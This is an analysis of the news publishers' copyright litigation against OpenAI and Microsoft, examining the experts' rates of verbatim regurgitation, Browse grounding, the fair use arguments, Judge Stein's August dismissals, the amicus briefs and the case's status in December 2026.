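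The publishers' evidence of copying for training comes from comparing texts. The Times and the Daily News group seek judgment only on articles where 80% of the article's three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. They would leave weaker matches to a jury. This evidence does not depend on ChatGPT's logs, so it would be just as strong if the sanctions motion failed.

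The publishers answered the defendants' motions on 23 October with a brief, which PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises. They argue that training and grounding both serve the articles' original purpose of delivering news to readers. Under the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, a copier whose purpose is close to the original's needs a particular justification. The publishers say OpenAI and Microsoft had no such justification, because the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need news content to generalise.

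OpenAI opposed the publishers' motion the same day. It argued that the publishers confuse training with Browse, which lets ChatGPT discuss current news, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). It also said it had filtered out the publishers' domains with a blocklist and had not bypassed paywalls. A domain blocklist would still let in copies of articles posted on other sites.

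### Twenty-four copies in 20 million chats

OpenAI's main evidence that copying is rare comes from the sample of 20 million chats that the publishers want to bar. OpenAI's expert searched the sample for the works at issue and found 24 instances of "verbatim regurgitation".

OpenAI does not define "verbatim" in the public version of its brief, so readers cannot tell from it how many words in a row had to match or whether one changed word would disqualify a passage. It is also unclear whether the 24 include sentences from pages that ChatGPT had just fetched.

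These choices could change the count greatly. A rule requiring an exact match of a whole passage would miss the ferry answer because two words were changed. A rule requiring only eight matching words in a row would also count stock phrases and famous quotations. Neither rule would count a close paraphrase, which may be one reason the total is so far below the 200 to 1,200 relevant chats that the publishers' July 2025 estimate implied.

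Twenty-four copies in 20 million chats is 1.2 per million. A count that small is uncertain even if the sample is perfect. If the copies occurred independently of one another, the 95% range around 24 runs from about 15 to 36, or 0.8 to 1.8 per million. At that rate, 10 billion chats would contain about 12,000 copies, with a range of roughly 7,700 to 17,900. These ranges account only for chance, not for copies that the redactions hid from the search or for any difference between the chats OpenAI lost and the ones it kept.

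The publishers' experts ran their own searches, and OpenAI quotes their results.

| Whose expert | Copies per million chats | Copies in 10 billion chats at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.2 | 12,000 |
| The Times and the Daily News group | 1.1 | 11,000 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.08 | 800 |
| The Intercept | 0.02 | 200 |

If each publisher's expert searched only for that publisher's work, the four rates add up to 1.4 per million, close to OpenAI's figure. The two sides therefore seem to agree on roughly how many exact copies are in the chats they searched. This agreement doesn't show that the sample is representative, because any distortion in it would affect every expert who used it.

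The Intercept's rate is one in 50 million, so its expert must have searched more than the 20 million chats in the sample. Elsewhere in its brief, OpenAI mentions a total of 108 million, which matches the sample plus the 88 million Project Giraffe chats. The two sides' opening expert reports identified 68 alleged regurgitations across all 108 million. Even if all 68 were in the Giraffe chats, the rate there would be about 0.8 per million, below the rate OpenAI's expert found in the sample. Such a low rate is awkward for the publishers because copied text should be more common in the Giraffe chats, which predate OpenAI's filter. However, the experts may have searched those chats less thoroughly or used stricter rules, and OpenAI's brief does not break down the 68.

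The longest verbatim passages OpenAI reports are 29 and 43 words. The order of its citations suggests that these are the longest found by the experts for the Center for Investigative Reporting and Ziff Davis, respectively. OpenAI gives no such figure for the Times.

### Why a rare copy can still infringe

The low rate helps OpenAI most on the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), which binds Stein, the Second Circuit held that the effect must be "meaningful or significant", not just some lost sales. If all 12,000 copies were 43 words long, they would total about 516,000 words, as much text as some 340 copies of the ferry story. Few people would cancel a subscription because of that much text scattered over 10 billion chats.

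But infringement doesn't require a minimum rate. If a printer pirates one book in a million print jobs, the author can still sue. OpenAI accepts in a footnote that a claim about any particular output "would require a separate analysis", which would compare that output with the article. A 29-word passage might be too short to infringe, or might itself be fair use, but the millions of chats without copied text would have little bearing on either question.

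Verbatim copying is also only a small part of the harm the publishers allege, since ChatGPT can draw readers away from a news site without copying a sentence. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, who wrote that publishers face an "existential threat" from AI products that are "largely substitutive". His statement is useful evidence for the publishers because it comes from inside the company.

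OpenAI relies on a study by the economist Avi Goldfarb, who analysed data on individual users and found that adopting ChatGPT did not affect their visits to the publishers' sites. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticise his work but offer no empirical analysis of their own. It also points to the Times's record subscriber numbers, although the Times might have gained subscribers faster without ChatGPT.

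OpenAI argues that this kind of loss doesn't count legally, because nobody owns facts and a reader who only wants the facts can lawfully get them elsewhere. The publishers reply that fair use is a defence, so OpenAI has to prove that there is no harm.

The publishers also argue that cheap AI-written articles will crowd out real reporting, a theory called market dilution. They calculate that generating a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's published prices. Neither this theory nor the argument about lost visits depends on how often ChatGPT copies text word for word.

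### What OpenAI would lose

If the court barred OpenAI from using the sample, the company could no longer cite the count of 24, and probably could not cite the rates that the publishers' experts calculated from the same chats. It could still cite the Giraffe chats, which contain at most 68 of the alleged copies in 88 million conversations.

OpenAI could also still use its expert's experiments as evidence. In one, the expert submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. In another, he used more than 9,400 prompts designed to force copying from 19 articles and recovered an average of 2.3% of their content.

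Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts, non-public models and settings unavailable in the ordinary chatbot. OpenAI says they got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' works, and on average less than 4.4% of each partially copied work.

These experiments are a poor substitute for real chats because they measure what a model can be made to produce, while the dispute about market harm is largely about what ordinary users receive. The result of zero in 68,000 rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 44 per million for prompts of that kind. The forced-copying result is weak support for OpenAI for a different reason. The Times's archive is so large that 2.6% of its works would be about 157,000 articles.

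A finding that the logs show "substantial and systematic" copying would hurt OpenAI much more. OpenAI could no longer argue that regurgitation is "rare and isolated". It makes that argument under the fair use factors on purpose and market harm, and in its defence to the copyright-information claim.

| Question for the court | If OpenAI could not use the sample | If the court treated systematic copying as proved |
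|---|---|---|
| Was training transformative? | Almost no change | The publishers could more easily distinguish earlier rulings on AI training |
| Did training harm the market? | OpenAI would lose its count of 24 but keep its traffic study and experiments | OpenAI could not call copying rare, but could deny that it cost sales |
| Did ChatGPT's answers infringe? | OpenAI would have less context to offer for the publishers' examples | The publishers would still have to prove copying article by article |
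| Was grounding lawful? | Little change, because OpenAI defends the practice itself | Fair use and the implied licence would remain open |
| Did OpenAI illegally remove copyright information? | A slightly weaker defence | OpenAI would lose much of one of its three defences |

The finding could indirectly affect the training question. OpenAI relies on *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, but the plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege that users received infringing copies, and Meta's model in *Kadrey* produced no more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book. The publishers could argue that systematic regurgitation makes their case different. The Times already argues that those rulings differ because the plaintiffs did not show that AI outputs competed with their work, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

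That argument would be of limited help, because Stein would still have to decide whether OpenAI copied the articles for a new purpose, and the contents of later chats provide little evidence of that. In *Authors Guild v. Google*, the plaintiffs' experts extracted 16% of a book from Google's search results, and the Second Circuit still found fair use. The sanctions also would not affect the claims about how OpenAI acquired the articles. One of these claims concerns an archive of more than 1.8 million Times articles from 1987 to 2007, licensed only for non-commercial education, research and technology development related to language.

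### What a finding about grounding would settle

A finding of systematic grounding would be less useful to the publishers than a finding of regurgitation, because OpenAI does not deny that Browse reads news sites. OpenAI says Browse first receives links and short snippets from Microsoft's Bing search engine, then decides which pages to request. It says that in more than 96% of the alleged infringements through Browse, it received only the snippets and never requested the page.

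The main dispute is whether Browse's use of news articles to write answers is legal. OpenAI compares it to research that extracts facts and puts them in new words. Stein has already accepted part of that argument by ruling that certain ChatGPT summaries of news articles were not substantially similar to the originals, as Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) notes. If most grounded answers are summaries of that kind, proving that ChatGPT produced very many would not make them infringing. The publishers would still have a claim over the copies Browse makes to write the answers, and over any answer that repeats an article's wording.

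OpenAI's argument about an implied licence rests on robots.txt, a file that sets out which parts of a website automated programs may visit. In March 2023 OpenAI announced how sites could use it to block Browse. Times employees discussed the announcement on 1 April 2023, but the paper waited nearly a year to block Browse. OpenAI says the delay amounts to consent for any copies made before the block. The publishers answer that copyright owners don't have to opt out, and that they objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing. The argument about suing is especially strong for the Times between 27 December 2023, when it sued, and its block in 2024, since it is hard to infer consent from a company already suing over the copying.

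### The claims Stein dismissed in August

Evidence of copying in ChatGPT's answers once also supported the claim that OpenAI and Microsoft contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users. Stein let the publishers pursue that claim in April 2025. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reported that he relied partly on more than 100 pages of sample outputs attached to the Times's complaint.

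On 6 August 2026 Judge Stein dismissed those claims for good, along with the Times's and the Daily News group's claims of trademark dilution. The publishers had agreed to drop the claims about users after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Cox Communications v. Sony*, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). Stein also refused to let the Times and the Daily News group add new theories of contributory infringement against Microsoft, because they had not justified the late change. In a separate order he dismissed Ziff Davis's matching claims but allowed it to refile those about newer models, including GPT-5.

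The August orders make the sanctions less useful to the publishers. Before the orders, a finding of systematic regurgitation could have been evidence that users were infringing with OpenAI's help. Now it would mainly help the publishers argue that OpenAI itself infringed and rebut its fair use defense. On the contributory claims, Stein mostly approved what the publishers had already conceded, though OpenAI presents the orders as proof that the case is failing.

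### The outside briefs

Many outsiders have urged Stein to treat training and live fetching as separate questions. The court received 52 friend-of-the-court briefs by the 30 October deadline. Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, counted 26 supporting the plaintiffs, 18 supporting the defendants and eight neutral. Stein approved the filing of 56 on 6 November, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The briefs address the authors' cases as well as the news cases.

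The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side. It argued that training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not. Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that OpenAI left this brief out when it published excerpts from 20 filings in its favour.

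The US government backs OpenAI on training, but under its reasoning a court could still rule differently on outputs. In a brief filed in early September, it argued that courts should judge fair use separately for each use, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. Courts would then assess internal copying to train a model separately from answers that may reproduce protected text.

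If Stein adopts this approach, he could rule for OpenAI on training and still let the claims about grounding and copied answers go to trial. The sanctions would then matter much more, because the rest of the case would be largely about what ChatGPT's logs contain. If he rules against OpenAI on training, the publishers could recover damages for millions of articles without proving that ChatGPT repeated any of them.

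### Where the case stands in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, no ruling on the summary judgment motions had been reported. The last briefs were due on 6 November, and Stein was to schedule oral argument after that. Axios reported in September that he was expected to decide within months whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027.

In the meantime, on 6 October, Stein barred the authors from relying on a study of market dilution, according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026). OpenAI had argued that the person who wrote it failed to disclose a conflict over its funding, which that person denies. The plaintiffs did not oppose the request, so the order is weak evidence of how Stein would rule on a contested request to ban the 20 million sample.

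Stein can decide whether training is fair use without waiting for a ruling on sanctions. Browse is more complicated because OpenAI wants him to decide it now, while the publishers say their grounding claims against OpenAI are not ready. Rule 56(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge postpone summary judgment if a party shows that it cannot yet present facts essential to its opposition. If Stein rules for OpenAI on Browse before ruling on sanctions, a later finding that ChatGPT systematically used the publishers' articles for grounding would have little effect.
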